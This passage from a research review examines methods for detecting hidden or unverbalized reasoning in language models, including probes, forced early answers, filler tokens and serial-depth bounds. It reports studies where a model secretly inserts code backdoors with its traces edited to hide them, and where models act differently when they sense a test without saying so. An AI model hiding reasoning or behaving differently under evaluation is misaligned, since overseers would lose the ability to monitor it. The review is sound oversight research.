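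For the reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. Harder problems had less direct paths overall, but more direct ones than their length would predict. For the other models, the corrected correlation was −0.04. In mathematics the corrected figures were +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for the others, and in the logic puzzles they were +0.26 and +0.24, so the programming result is not a general sign of reasoning training.

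The difference in programming remained when the researchers analyzed right and wrong answers separately. Its size depended on how they corrected for length, and some corrections gave less stable results. Stronger effects were also associated with changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty in the written traces, so the path may reflect what the model writes as well as how it computes. The researchers describe the result as an association rather than a mechanism.

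### Subtracting non-thinking from thinking

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, a spotlight paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared activity in the two modes more directly. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. For each layer they trained a separate autoencoder on hidden states recorded while the model answered exam questions. The model answered each question once with a reasoning trace and once without, and the researchers calculated for every feature

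difference = average activation per token with thinking − average without

Zhang and colleagues called the features with the largest differences "reasoning features". These were most active in about the last quarter of the layers. The length, or norm, of the hidden state followed a similar pattern, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 across layers in four models. They therefore propose the norm as a measure of reasoning intensity that needs no autoencoder. They compare the norm to energy as an analogy, not as a measure of physical energy use.

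The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the state's norm tends to grow with depth whatever the text, and a larger norm tends to produce larger feature activations. Two measures that both rise with depth will correlate across layers even if only one of them is related to reasoning.

Their mathematical argument also assumes pure insertion. It treats the average hidden state during thinking as the non-thinking state plus a reasoning part at nearly a right angle to it. If the original state has length 100 and the added part has length 30, the new length is √(100² + 30²), or about 104. Zhang and colleagues report that the two parts are almost at right angles, but this does not show that the added part is reasoning rather than, for example, the model's writing style when it thinks aloud.

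In another test, the researchers shrank unusually large hidden states in the late layers to a tenth of their size. This harmed performance much more than shrinking randomly chosen ones. The large states clearly matter, but shrinking a large vector also removes more than shrinking a small one by the same factor.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features found by this kind of subtraction respond to reasoning or merely to its vocabulary. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into the web text, between 45 and 90 percent of the features became more active.

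That range includes small effects; in the 14 main combinations, between 23 and 66 percent of the features showed a large effect. For features that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had another language model search for counterexamples. The model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and it reworded reasoning text so that the feature no longer activated. None of the 248 features tested met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

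This is a strict standard, because a feature could track reasoning fairly well and still have a few exceptions that a determined search would find. Reasoning could also involve many features together. Ma and colleagues compared different texts, while Zhang and colleagues compared two answers to the same question, so Ma and colleagues' result doesn't directly refute the earlier one. But it does make a label such as "reasoning feature" hard to accept without testing whether the feature responds to wording.

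### Which explanations the studies exclude

Friston's objection to subtracting brain scans applies to all these comparisons. A difference in activity may come from the topic, the length, an unfamiliar problem or the model's confidence. The four studies of hidden states deal with some of these possibilities:

| Study | Length | Topic and wording |
|---|---|---|
| Furuya and Tanimura | Average per token; one check among responses of similar length | Same problems in the experiments that changed reasoning demands; wording not matched |
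| Gjølbye and colleagues | Statistical correction | Same problems for both kinds of model; wording not matched |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average per token for features, but totals in some comparisons | Same questions in both modes; wording not matched |
| Ma and colleagues | Excerpts of 64 tokens | Tests of inserted words and paraphrases |

The totals matter because Zhang and colleagues found larger summed norms on harder sets of questions, where models usually write more tokens. None of the studies fully controls for novelty or confidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 between the norm and the model's output uncertainty as support for their measure. A high norm may therefore partly mean that the model is unsure what to write next.

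Researchers can save every hidden state with almost no noise, so the recordings are detailed enough to capture a short step. The summaries are much coarser. If one token in a 1,000-token response had twice the usual movement, StALT would rise by only about 0.1 percent. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded every tenth token at five layers, so they would probably miss that token.

None of the four studies tested whether its measure could detect reasoning that a model deliberately withheld. Furuya and Tanimura mainly separated right from wrong answers, and Gjølbye and colleagues studied how activity during written solutions varied with difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used answers without a written reasoning trace as their example of not reasoning. That is a poor baseline for finding unreported computation, because a model that worked something out without writing it down would be counted as not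 reasoning.

A better test would keep the output the same. Researchers could ask a model to copy a fixed sentence while adding two numbers, then ask for the sum right after. In a control condition, the model would copy the same sentence while only remembering the numbers. If a measure distinguished the two conditions on new sentences and new numbers, topic, length and wording would be much less likely to explain the difference. The researchers would still have to check that the model did the addition while copying, rather than when asked for the sum.

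## Stopping a model early to find when its answer was available

To find out whether a model has already done a sum while copying a sentence, researchers can interrupt it and ask for the answer. Psychologists also interrupt people, largely because response times are hard to compare when people can trade accuracy for speed.

### Small errors and large differences in time

In *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, Pachella (1973) questioned the usual assumption that a response time is the shortest time in which a person can answer correctly. People typically get 2 or 3 percent of answers wrong on timed tasks that they would almost never get wrong without a clock, so they must be answering slightly too soon. If they hurry more in one condition than in another, the difference in response time reflects the hurrying as well as the mental work.

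The problem is worst where accuracy is high, because accuracy rises quickly at first as people slow down and then levels off. Near the top, a tiny gain in accuracy can take a lot of time. In an experiment by Theios, people named digits that appeared with different probabilities. They took 356 ms for the rarest digits and 346 ms for the most common. Theios concluded that probability had no effect, although people got 6 percent of the rarest digits wrong and only 2 percent of the most common.

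A second experiment repeated one of the conditions almost exactly, but people's error rate was below 1 percent instead of 2 percent, and they took about 100 ms longer. Pachella therefore suggested that equal care with every digit might have added as much as 100 ms to the time for the rarest ones, which is more than Donders's estimate for recognition and choice together.

Donders threw out any series that contained an error, but this does not solve the problem, because someone who makes no errors may be answering as fast as possible or taking twice as long as necessary.

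### Deadlines and signals

An experimenter can instead set the response time and measure accuracy. In a 1969 experiment, Pachella and Fisher asked people which of ten positions a bar occupied, either without time pressure or with a deadline of 1, 0.7 or 0.4 seconds. This gave a curve of accuracy against time for each type of display. Lowering the contrast between the bar and the background delayed the whole curve by a constant amount, while moving the positions closer together made accuracy rise more slowly. Comparing two average response times could not have distinguished these effects.

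People can prepare for a deadline they know about. In the response-signal method, which dates from 1973, they must answer when a signal appears, and they can't predict when that will be. An early signal forces them to answer from partial information, as Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, explains. Researchers often fit the results with a curve of this form:

accuracy at time t = g + (c − g) × (1 − e^(−r(t − t₀)))

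Here g is the accuracy of guessing, t₀ is the time at which answers become better than guesses, r is the rate of improvement, and c is the ceiling. According to *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*, the psychologist Wickelgren argued that such curves would be far better than single response times, because the delay, the rise and the ceiling could each reflect a different mental process. Heitz and Engle, for example, compared people with high and low working-memory capacity on a task with distracting letters. Both groups started at guessing and reached about the same ceiling, but the low-capacity group improved more slowly.

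Controlling when people answer can also change what they do. Pachella warned that people under pressure may process information differently from people who answer at their own pace. When the signal to answer comes late, people may hold back an answer they already have. Heitz describes a version that avoids this delay by letting people answer whenever they are ready, unless a signal interrupts them first.

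### Cutting off a reasoning trace

A forced answer works much like the response to a signal. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) let a model write a complete reasoning trace, then cut the trace after a fixed number of tokens. They add a short text that closes the reasoning and calculate the probability of each answer letter as the next token. The most probable letter is the forced answer. If the trace ended before the cut, they use the model's own answer, as in the version of the signal method that Heitz describes for people.

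The method has two advantages over the human version. The model cannot prepare for the interruption, because researchers cut the trace after the model has written it. They can also cut the same trace at many points, whereas a person cannot return to the same state after answering a question.

Carlon and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on 500 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, each with up to ten options.

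| Where they cut the trace | Accuracy | Points below the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 50.4% | 26.4 |
| After 512 tokens | 60.0% | 16.8 |
| After 2,048 tokens | 70.8% | 6.0 |
| After 8,192 tokens | 76.6% | 0.2 |
| Full trace | 76.8% | 0 |

The gap between the model's accuracy and its ceiling roughly halves with every thousand tokens, so the curve has much the same shape as the human one. But it starts far above the roughly 10 percent expected from guessing, because the model can answer many of the questions without a reasoning trace.

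Average accuracy can rise smoothly even if individual answers don't form gradually. Psychologists once explained the human curve as a mixture of pure guesses and finished decisions, with the share of finished decisions rising over time. That does not fully explain the human curve, but the model's curve is partly such a mixture. In a second experiment on the same questions, accuracy at 512 tokens was 59.7 percent, and 18.2 percentage points of that came from traces that had already ended with the right answer.

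### Why the content of the trace matters

A longer trace might improve a forced answer even if its reasoning doesn't help, for example by making the model more likely to respond with a letter. Carlon and colleagues therefore replaced the partial trace with one of equal length from another question, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 17.8 points. Accuracy with random tokens, or with the original tokens shuffled, was between its levels with the original trace and with the other question's trace.

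Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) ran similar controls on five models and two question sets in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. The table shows how accuracy changed, compared with no reasoning, when they inserted text as long as the full trace.

| Inserted text | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
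| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The improvement therefore comes mostly from the trace's information about the particular question. Shuffled traces still provide some of the improvement, presumably because they contain the right answer's key words. A coherent trace about the wrong question can be worse than nonsense, which suggests that the model uses the text it receives even when it should ignore it.

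### Runs that are still unfinished

If researchers study only the traces that the model was still writing at the cut, later cuts leave them with harder questions, because harder questions tend to get longer traces. This restriction seems natural, since those are the only traces the cut interrupts.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. After 500 tokens, no trace has finished, and 60 of the forced answers are right. After 8,000 tokens, 80 traces have finished, 72 with the right answer, and 8 of the 20 answers forced from the unfinished traces are right. Accuracy among unfinished traces has fallen from 60 to 40 percent, although accuracy over all the questions has risen from 60 to 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but selection can be this severe in practice. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, only 18.7 percent of Qwen3-14B's traces were unfinished at 8,192 tokens.

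Carlon and colleagues therefore report results for finished and unfinished traces both together and separately. When they told Qwen3-14B to be concise and give priority to an early usable answer, its accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7 to 63.5 percent. Much of the gain came from finishing sooner, as traces that had ended with the right answer contributed 31.9 points instead of 18.2. But where the model had not finished either with or without the instruction, accuracy was still 2.7 points higher with it, so the partial reasoning had probably improved too.

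Lower effort settings mostly made the model stop earlier. Carlon and colleagues cut high-effort traces from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at the length where the low- or medium-effort trace for the same question had ended. The lower-effort reasoning led to the right answer 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more often than the cut high-effort reasoning. When both traces were instead cut at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions on which only the lower-effort trace had ended. Where both were unfinished, the differences were small and went in both directions. High effort could still be more accurate when the model was allowed to finish, so the setting partly controls a tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

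### An available answer is not a decision

Carlon and colleagues warn that a forced answer measures "which answer is available, not when the model decided". The two can differ because the request for an answer starts new computation. For example, a model may collect the relevant facts but compare the options only when the closing text makes it respond.

A model can also change an answer that was available early. Ballon and colleagues compared forced answers given without reasoning to those given after the full trace. Between 4 and 5 percent of answers on MMLU-Pro and 7 to 11 percent on GPQA Diamond went from right to wrong. In these cases, it would be a mistake to date the model's decision to its first correct forced answer.

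But a wrong forced answer doesn't mean the model was close to a wrong conclusion. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to another, usually stronger, model. When the traces came from the first fifth of the reasoning on GPQA Diamond, the second model was right 21 to 34 percent of the time if it had to answer immediately, and 43 to 68 percent if it could continue reasoning. Immediate answers often repeated the mistake in the partial trace.

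Formatting in the trace can also distort forced answers. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell over the last 10 percent of the trace. The cause was a typesetting command for drawing a box around an answer, which appeared in 27 percent of its traces and biased the forced answer towards "A". Comparing forced answers with the model's own answers can catch this kind of error. In the separate validation by Carlon and colleagues, the two agreed in at least 98.3 percent of cases when the trace was complete.

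### Reading the answer from activations

Asking a model for its answer may itself produce the answer, so researchers can instead try to read it from the model's internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, the interpretability company Goodfire compared this approach with forced answers and with a text monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far. The monitor named the answer the model had settled on in the trace or replied that the text did not yet indicate one.

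To read the activations, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Goodfire reports that simple probes using the hidden state at a single token never exceeded 31.85 percent accuracy on four-option questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The successful probes combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learned how much weight to give each one. The best probe for the easier questions predicted the model's answer correctly 87.98 percent of the time, averaged over every position in the trace.

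Those easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected exam set that mostly tests recall. For both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, probes and forced answers predicted the eventual answer far better than chance from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could find it in the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved together, at least for DeepSeek-R1.

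Goodfire calculated the difference between how fast the probe or forced answer gained accuracy over the trace and how fast the monitor did. A difference near zero means that they improved at about the same rate.

| Model and method compared with the monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
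| gpt-oss-120b, forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For gpt-oss-120b, the values on the hard questions are still about half of those on the easy ones, so difficulty alone doesn't determine how much reasoning is performative. The measure compares only rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed 10 points ahead of the monitor throughout would get a value of zero, even though the text always lagged behind the internal state.

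Smaller models in the DeepSeek-R1 family usually needed more of the trace on the same easy questions. For the model with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This fits the idea that a model uses the text to work out an answer when it can't recall one, and that the text is otherwise performative.

### What the rest of the trace is for

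In Goodfire's clearest example of performative reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90 percent as soon as the prompt ended. The model still wrote in its trace that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

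On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an option that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, a difference in Python 3 came up in the trace, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Stopping the trace when the probe reached 90 percent confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

Goodfire tested how much the later text contributes by using the probe's prediction as the answer once the probe's confidence reached a threshold. At 95 percent confidence, this saved 67.7 percent of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7 percent of its accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, it saved 33.4 percent of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. So on the easier MMLU-Redux questions, about two thirds of the generation time came after the probe could confidently predict the answer.

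The small loss of accuracy on the easy questions suggests that the later text occasionally corrects a mistake. Training that rewards correct answers and barely penalizes length can encourage a model to keep checking. Goodfire makes the same point and says that "performative" does not imply deception.

Goodfire also counted passages of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realization in the traces. These made up 2.0 percent of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90 percent confident throughout, and 4.5 percent in the others, so a "wait" in the text is some evidence of uncertainty about the question. But it does not reliably mark the moment when an internal prediction changes. In some comparisons the text followed a change in the probe's prediction, and in others it seemed to come first.

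Probes also measure availability, so they can find information that the model never uses, just as forcing a model to answer early can produce an answer it had not yet reached. To show that the model relies on the early answer, researchers would have to change that answer inside the network and see whether the final answer changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

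### A score for hidden reasoning

These methods show that an answer is available before the text states it, but not whether any reasoning is missing from the text. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, propose a more direct test, the Hidden CoT Detection Score (CoT stands for chain of thought). They give a model the same question with an instruction to reason step by step, with an instruction to answer directly, and with no instruction about reasoning. They then check whether the response given without instructions is more like the step-by-step response or the direct one.

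The comparison uses six measurements. Two describe the model's uncertainty about the next token, namely its average and its trend over the response. Another is the time per output token. The remaining three are how often the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, how much accuracy falls when an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog precedes the question, and how much it falls when the researchers suppress influential steps inside the network. After putting the measurements on a common scale, they calculate

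score = distance from neutral to direct − distance from neutral to step-by-step

If the neutral response is 3.0 units from the direct one and 1.5 from the step-by-step one, the score is +1.5. A positive score means the neutral response looks more like explicit reasoning.

On 50 school mathematics problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored +1.87 and the ordinary version +1.41. But before the researchers corrected for response length, the score was also significantly positive in five of eight control tests, which used single-step sums and simple facts that should need no hidden reasoning. After the correction, only one of the eight was significantly positive, and it was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may also remove real signal, because reasoning can itself make a response longer.

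Removing time per token raised the score for both models on both software systems, which is unsurprising if a standard model does a fixed amount of work for each token.

The reasoning version also did not follow the instruction to answer directly. In a separate test it still wrote 575 tokens on average, so the researchers had to insert a fabricated statement that it had finished thinking. They inserted the same statement in the neutral condition. The result depends heavily on this, because when the statement was left out of the neutral condition, the uncorrected score was twice as high for single-step sums as for the mathematics problems.

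More seriously, the neutral responses often contained visible reasoning. On a set of yes-or-no questions, their median length was 254 tokens for the ordinary version and 1,012 for the reasoning version, compared with 6 for direct answers. A positive score may therefore mean only that the model reasons in writing unless told not to. Singh and colleagues say that the score does not prove that a hidden trace exists, and they had no cases where they knew there was one. The control tests can estimate false alarms, but the study does not show what share of hidden reasoning the score would detect.

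The results have also become narrower. An earlier conference abstract by Singh and colleagues reported clearly positive scores for the ordinary version on both the mathematics and the yes-or-no questions. After the correction for length, the ordinary version's scores on the yes-or-no questions were +0.29 and −0.15 on the two systems, neither distinguishable from zero.

### Predicting the next written step

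Another approach uses traces with known gaps. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues reasoned that if a model skips a step in its trace, a smaller, trusted model should predict the next step less accurately. They collected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces on programming problems and deleted random pieces. In some cases Claude also had the secret task of putting a backdoor in the program, and the researchers made another set of traces by having a model cut out the passages about the backdoor.

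They tested two measures of predictability. Perplexity works token by token. If the small model gives the N actual tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a perplexity of 2. If the text jumps ahead and the last token's probability drops to 0.1, the perplexity rises to 3.4. In the other method, the small model writes its own version of the next sentence, and a third model judges whether that version captures the actual next step. A trace's score is the share of sentences that the small model gets right.

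For comparison, Ivanova and colleagues asked a model whether a trace had skipped any reasoning. The model flagged 13 percent of intact honest traces and only 31 percent of traces with 20 percent of the text deleted. If one trace in a hundred had such gaps, only about one in 40 flagged traces would actually have them.

Sentence prediction did much better. It separated intact honest traces from those with random deletions almost perfectly. When a randomly chosen honest trace was paired with a randomly chosen trace whose backdoor passages had been removed, the edited trace had the lower score 92.5 percent of the time. Perplexity was little better than chance in this comparison. It takes little compute, though, and a provider that already uses speculative decoding could get it from the small drafting model with almost no extra computation.

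These figures probably overstate how well the method detects missing steps. The small model was given only the innocent programming task, so even an intact trace about a backdoor would be hard for it to predict. Removing the backdoor passages made the traces easier to predict, although it created gaps. The method must therefore be at least partly measuring unusual content. Ivanova and colleagues also chose their thresholds after seeing the results, picking those that gave the best separation, and they tested only one kind of programming problem.

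A commenter on the post raised the more basic objection that deleting text from a finished trace leaves later sentences that depend on the missing ones. A model that does a step inside its forward passes may never write anything that depends on missing text, and a model that hides a step on purpose could make the remaining text read smoothly. Such traces would probably be harder to detect than ones with pieces cut out. Ivanova and colleagues call the deletions a crude approximation of true hidden reasoning.

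The commenter suggested using a task that a model can do in a single forward pass and has a reason, or an instruction, to leave out of its trace. Researchers could then check from the answers that the model had done the work, and the model would have written the trace itself.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, use a similar kind of ground truth. They trained models to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) more often when a request looked like a test than when it looked like ordinary use. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning traces until no detectable mention of a test remained. The models still used type hints more often in the test-like cases, by 7.0 percent in the main model and 65.3 percent in a smaller one.

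The difference in behavior shows that the models still distinguished the two situations when their traces did not mention the distinction. This is better evidence of unreported computation than a deleted sentence, but the computation need not have involved a chain of reasoning. Training may have linked test-like wording directly to type hints. The trace would then have omitted only a cue that affected the output, not any intermediate steps.

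## Reasoning and planning that add no measurable time

Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models that behaved differently in tests than in ordinary use without mentioning that distinction in their traces. This need not have added any time, because a standard model's forward pass takes the same time whatever it computes.

Response time can therefore show no sign of this kind of reasoning. Researchers have instead tried to measure how much reasoning a model could do without writing anything down. Some test which questions models can answer without a written reasoning trace. Others use the network's design to calculate the longest chain of operations that fits between two pieces of readable text.

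### Time horizons without a trace

The broadest test of the first kind is *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by researchers from Redwood Research and several other groups. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, their summary of the paper, Ward, Gould and Woodruff say they tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from reasoning in text before they answered.

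To compare questions from different fields, the researchers estimated how long each one takes a person with paper, a pencil and a calculator. They had recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and relied on estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. For each model they then fitted a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log t

where p is the chance that the model answers correctly and t is the human time. The model's time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50 percent. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of one-minute questions right and 20 percent of nine-minute questions. The two results lie equally far from 50 percent on this scale, so the horizon is halfway between one and nine minutes on a logarithmic scale, which is three minutes.

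GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, the longest of the 14. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

The researchers also measured difficulty in tokens. They had o3-mini, a reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and used the length of the shortest trace that led to a right answer. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. A trace of that length takes 30 seconds to generate at 20 ms per token, but GPT-5.5 could answer such questions about half the time without any of that delay.

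These results don't show that GPT-5.5 does the equivalent of three minutes of human thinking in a forward pass. It may remember the answers to some questions, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks include factual recall. It may solve others by a shorter route than people take, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added two numbers along parallel paths. The human times are also a weak point, because some of them weren't measured. Using only the questions that people had been timed on gave a similar doubling time of 349 days, but with a wide interval of 166 to 1,883 days.

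On the other hand, three minutes could be too low. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately, so better prompts or more practice may improve their results.

Horizons for software tasks that models complete with a trace have doubled about every 182 days. If both trends continued for two years, the horizon with a trace would grow about sixteenfold and the one without a trace about fourfold. Most of the recent progress has therefore come from reasoning that takes time and tokens, which an observer can measure. Ward and colleagues extrapolate that the horizon without a trace will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. They think three minutes may be enough to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to work out a complicated long-term plan.

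Difficult mathematics still seems to need written steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models often had the right answer to simple problems before it appeared in their reasoning traces, but that this early knowledge was largely undetectable on AIME competition problems.

### Answering by choice of language

In most tests of reasoning without a written trace, the model states its answer. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, instead had models indicate the answer by the language of their reply. One item tells the model to respond in a named foreign language if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller, then gives it an unrelated task. The model has to compare the sums before it writes the first word. Hagendorff and Fabi call this a reasoning leap between tokens.

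The study tested 18 models without reasoning traces on 4,000 items covering arithmetic, cause and effect, moral judgment, other people's beliefs and four other areas. GPT-4.5 did best, with about 75 percent correct. Grok-2 got 67 percent and Llama 4 Scout only 12 percent.

The correct reply was always in the foreign language, so a model that simply used any foreign language named in the prompt would have scored 100 percent. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore tested the models on 800 items in which English was correct. The models averaged 86.5 percent, and the researchers concluded that shortcuts were unlikely to be a major factor. But a model that always replied in English would get all 800 items right, so the control is weaker than it looks. Ruling out both habits would require comparing each model's scores on the two versions. A model that scored 75 percent on one and 86.5 percent on the other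 would clearly be using the content of the question.

In another experiment, Hagendorff and Fabi made the sums steadily larger. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4 percent and its score fell little as the sums grew, which could mean that it did the arithmetic. But GPT-4o mini also had a high average and declined little, despite scoring only 40 percent on the main benchmark. The foreign language was again always the correct choice, and they suspect that GPT-4o mini used a shortcut. They accept that they cannot reliably tell when a model stops reasoning and starts relying on cues.

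### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Some models that answer without a reasoning trace do better when the prompt contains extra text, even if it is meaningless. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations and required an immediate answer. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 followed the question. In another, the question appeared ten times.

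| Model | Question only | Counting to 100 | Question ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The count and the repetition add no new information about the problem, but they can give the model more room to compute. The model runs every prompt token through all its layers, and at each filler token it can use attention to read the question and work on part of it. It can then read those partial results when it produces the answer.

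Filler tokens give the model more parallel computation but not a longer chain of steps. Information moves only upwards through the layers within a prompt, so a result from layer 30 at one filler token can't reach layer 5 at the next. Greenblatt makes the same point but notes that filler can still help with problems that require many steps in a row.

Filler in the prompt also adds very little time, because the hardware processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. An observer could see the filler but would learn nothing from its content.

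The effect is fairly recent. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it, though it also showed that networks of the same type could use filler on certain tasks. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model for which Greenblatt measured a benefit.

### Reading the computation in the filler

Higher accuracy alone does not show what happens at the filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internal activity of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task used short systems of equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The model has to work out 102, 81 and 243 before it reaches the answer, 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. DeepSeek V3 had gained almost nothing from filler on Greenblatt's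 arithmetic, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

The researchers used the logit lens and found the intermediate values at the filler positions. The values appeared in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as when the model had no filler and did all the computation at the final position. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the token for that value. Computing over filler therefore resembles one forward pass spread over more positions, rather than written reasoning done silently.

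To check that the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues took 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different numbers, and copied the stored results at the filler positions from one problem to the other. This moved the answer implied by the copied results from 236th to 15th among the model's candidates for the next token. The model gave that answer in only 6.4 percent of cases, but the copying changed its answer in 34.7 percent. The filler positions therefore affect the answer without fully determining it.

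The researchers also recovered the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They used the logit lens to list tokens at the filler positions, subtracted what was common to all problems, and had another language model interpret the list. The best version of this method identified the right values in 82 to 94 percent of cases. The tasks had clear intermediate values, and less tidy reasoning would probably be harder to decode.

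A model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5 did so in 71 percent of attempts when told not to reason in words. Its accuracy in those attempts rose from 28.7 to 39.2 percent with 25 dots. At 20 ms per token, the dots would take half a second to generate. An observer could detect that delay and count the tokens, but would find no reasoning in the text.

Some gains from filler come from something other than work on the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 10 points on four-digit multiplication and 11 on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 improved by 7 points on multiplication but not on arithmetic, and GLM-5 did not clearly improve on either.

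They then blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from reading any of the earlier text. The filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples. The model cannot have used the filler tokens to work on the question, because those tokens had no access to it, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how attention was distributed. In Qwen3.5-397B, filler made of animal or fruit names lowered accuracy on multiplication from about 91 percent to almost zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving a short answer.

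The largest gain reported by Baherwani and colleagues is also the least reliable. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 61.7 to 91.7 percent, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into the model's reply through its interface, and they warn that selection may have affected the result. Judging by the printed margin of error, the higher figure was calculated from only about 80 of the 1,000 problems. Transplants such as those by Brauer and colleagues are much better evidence of hidden computation than an increase in accuracy.

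### Calculating opaque serial depth

Filler tokens do not change the length of the longest chain of steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, gives a way to calculate how long that chain can be.

The method treats a network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. An analyst then marks the points where the computation passes through something people can read, such as an output token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between one such point and the next.

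The paper works through a very small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations that must follow each other | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight; set negative values to zero | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply; add in two rounds; set negative values to zero | 4 |
| Output | Multiply; add in two rounds | 3 |

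Adding four numbers takes two rounds because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two results. The total depth is 9.

If each hidden layer had 1,024 units instead of four, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would be 25. The network would be 256 times as wide but less than three times as deep. If the original network runs three times in a row, writing a readable token after each run and passing on only that token, the opaque serial depth is still 9. If it instead passes on a list of numbers that nobody can interpret, the depth is 27.

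Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so researchers calculate the depth of a known circuit as an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,662 at the longest text it accepts, and only 340 comes from the length of the text.

### What counts as readable

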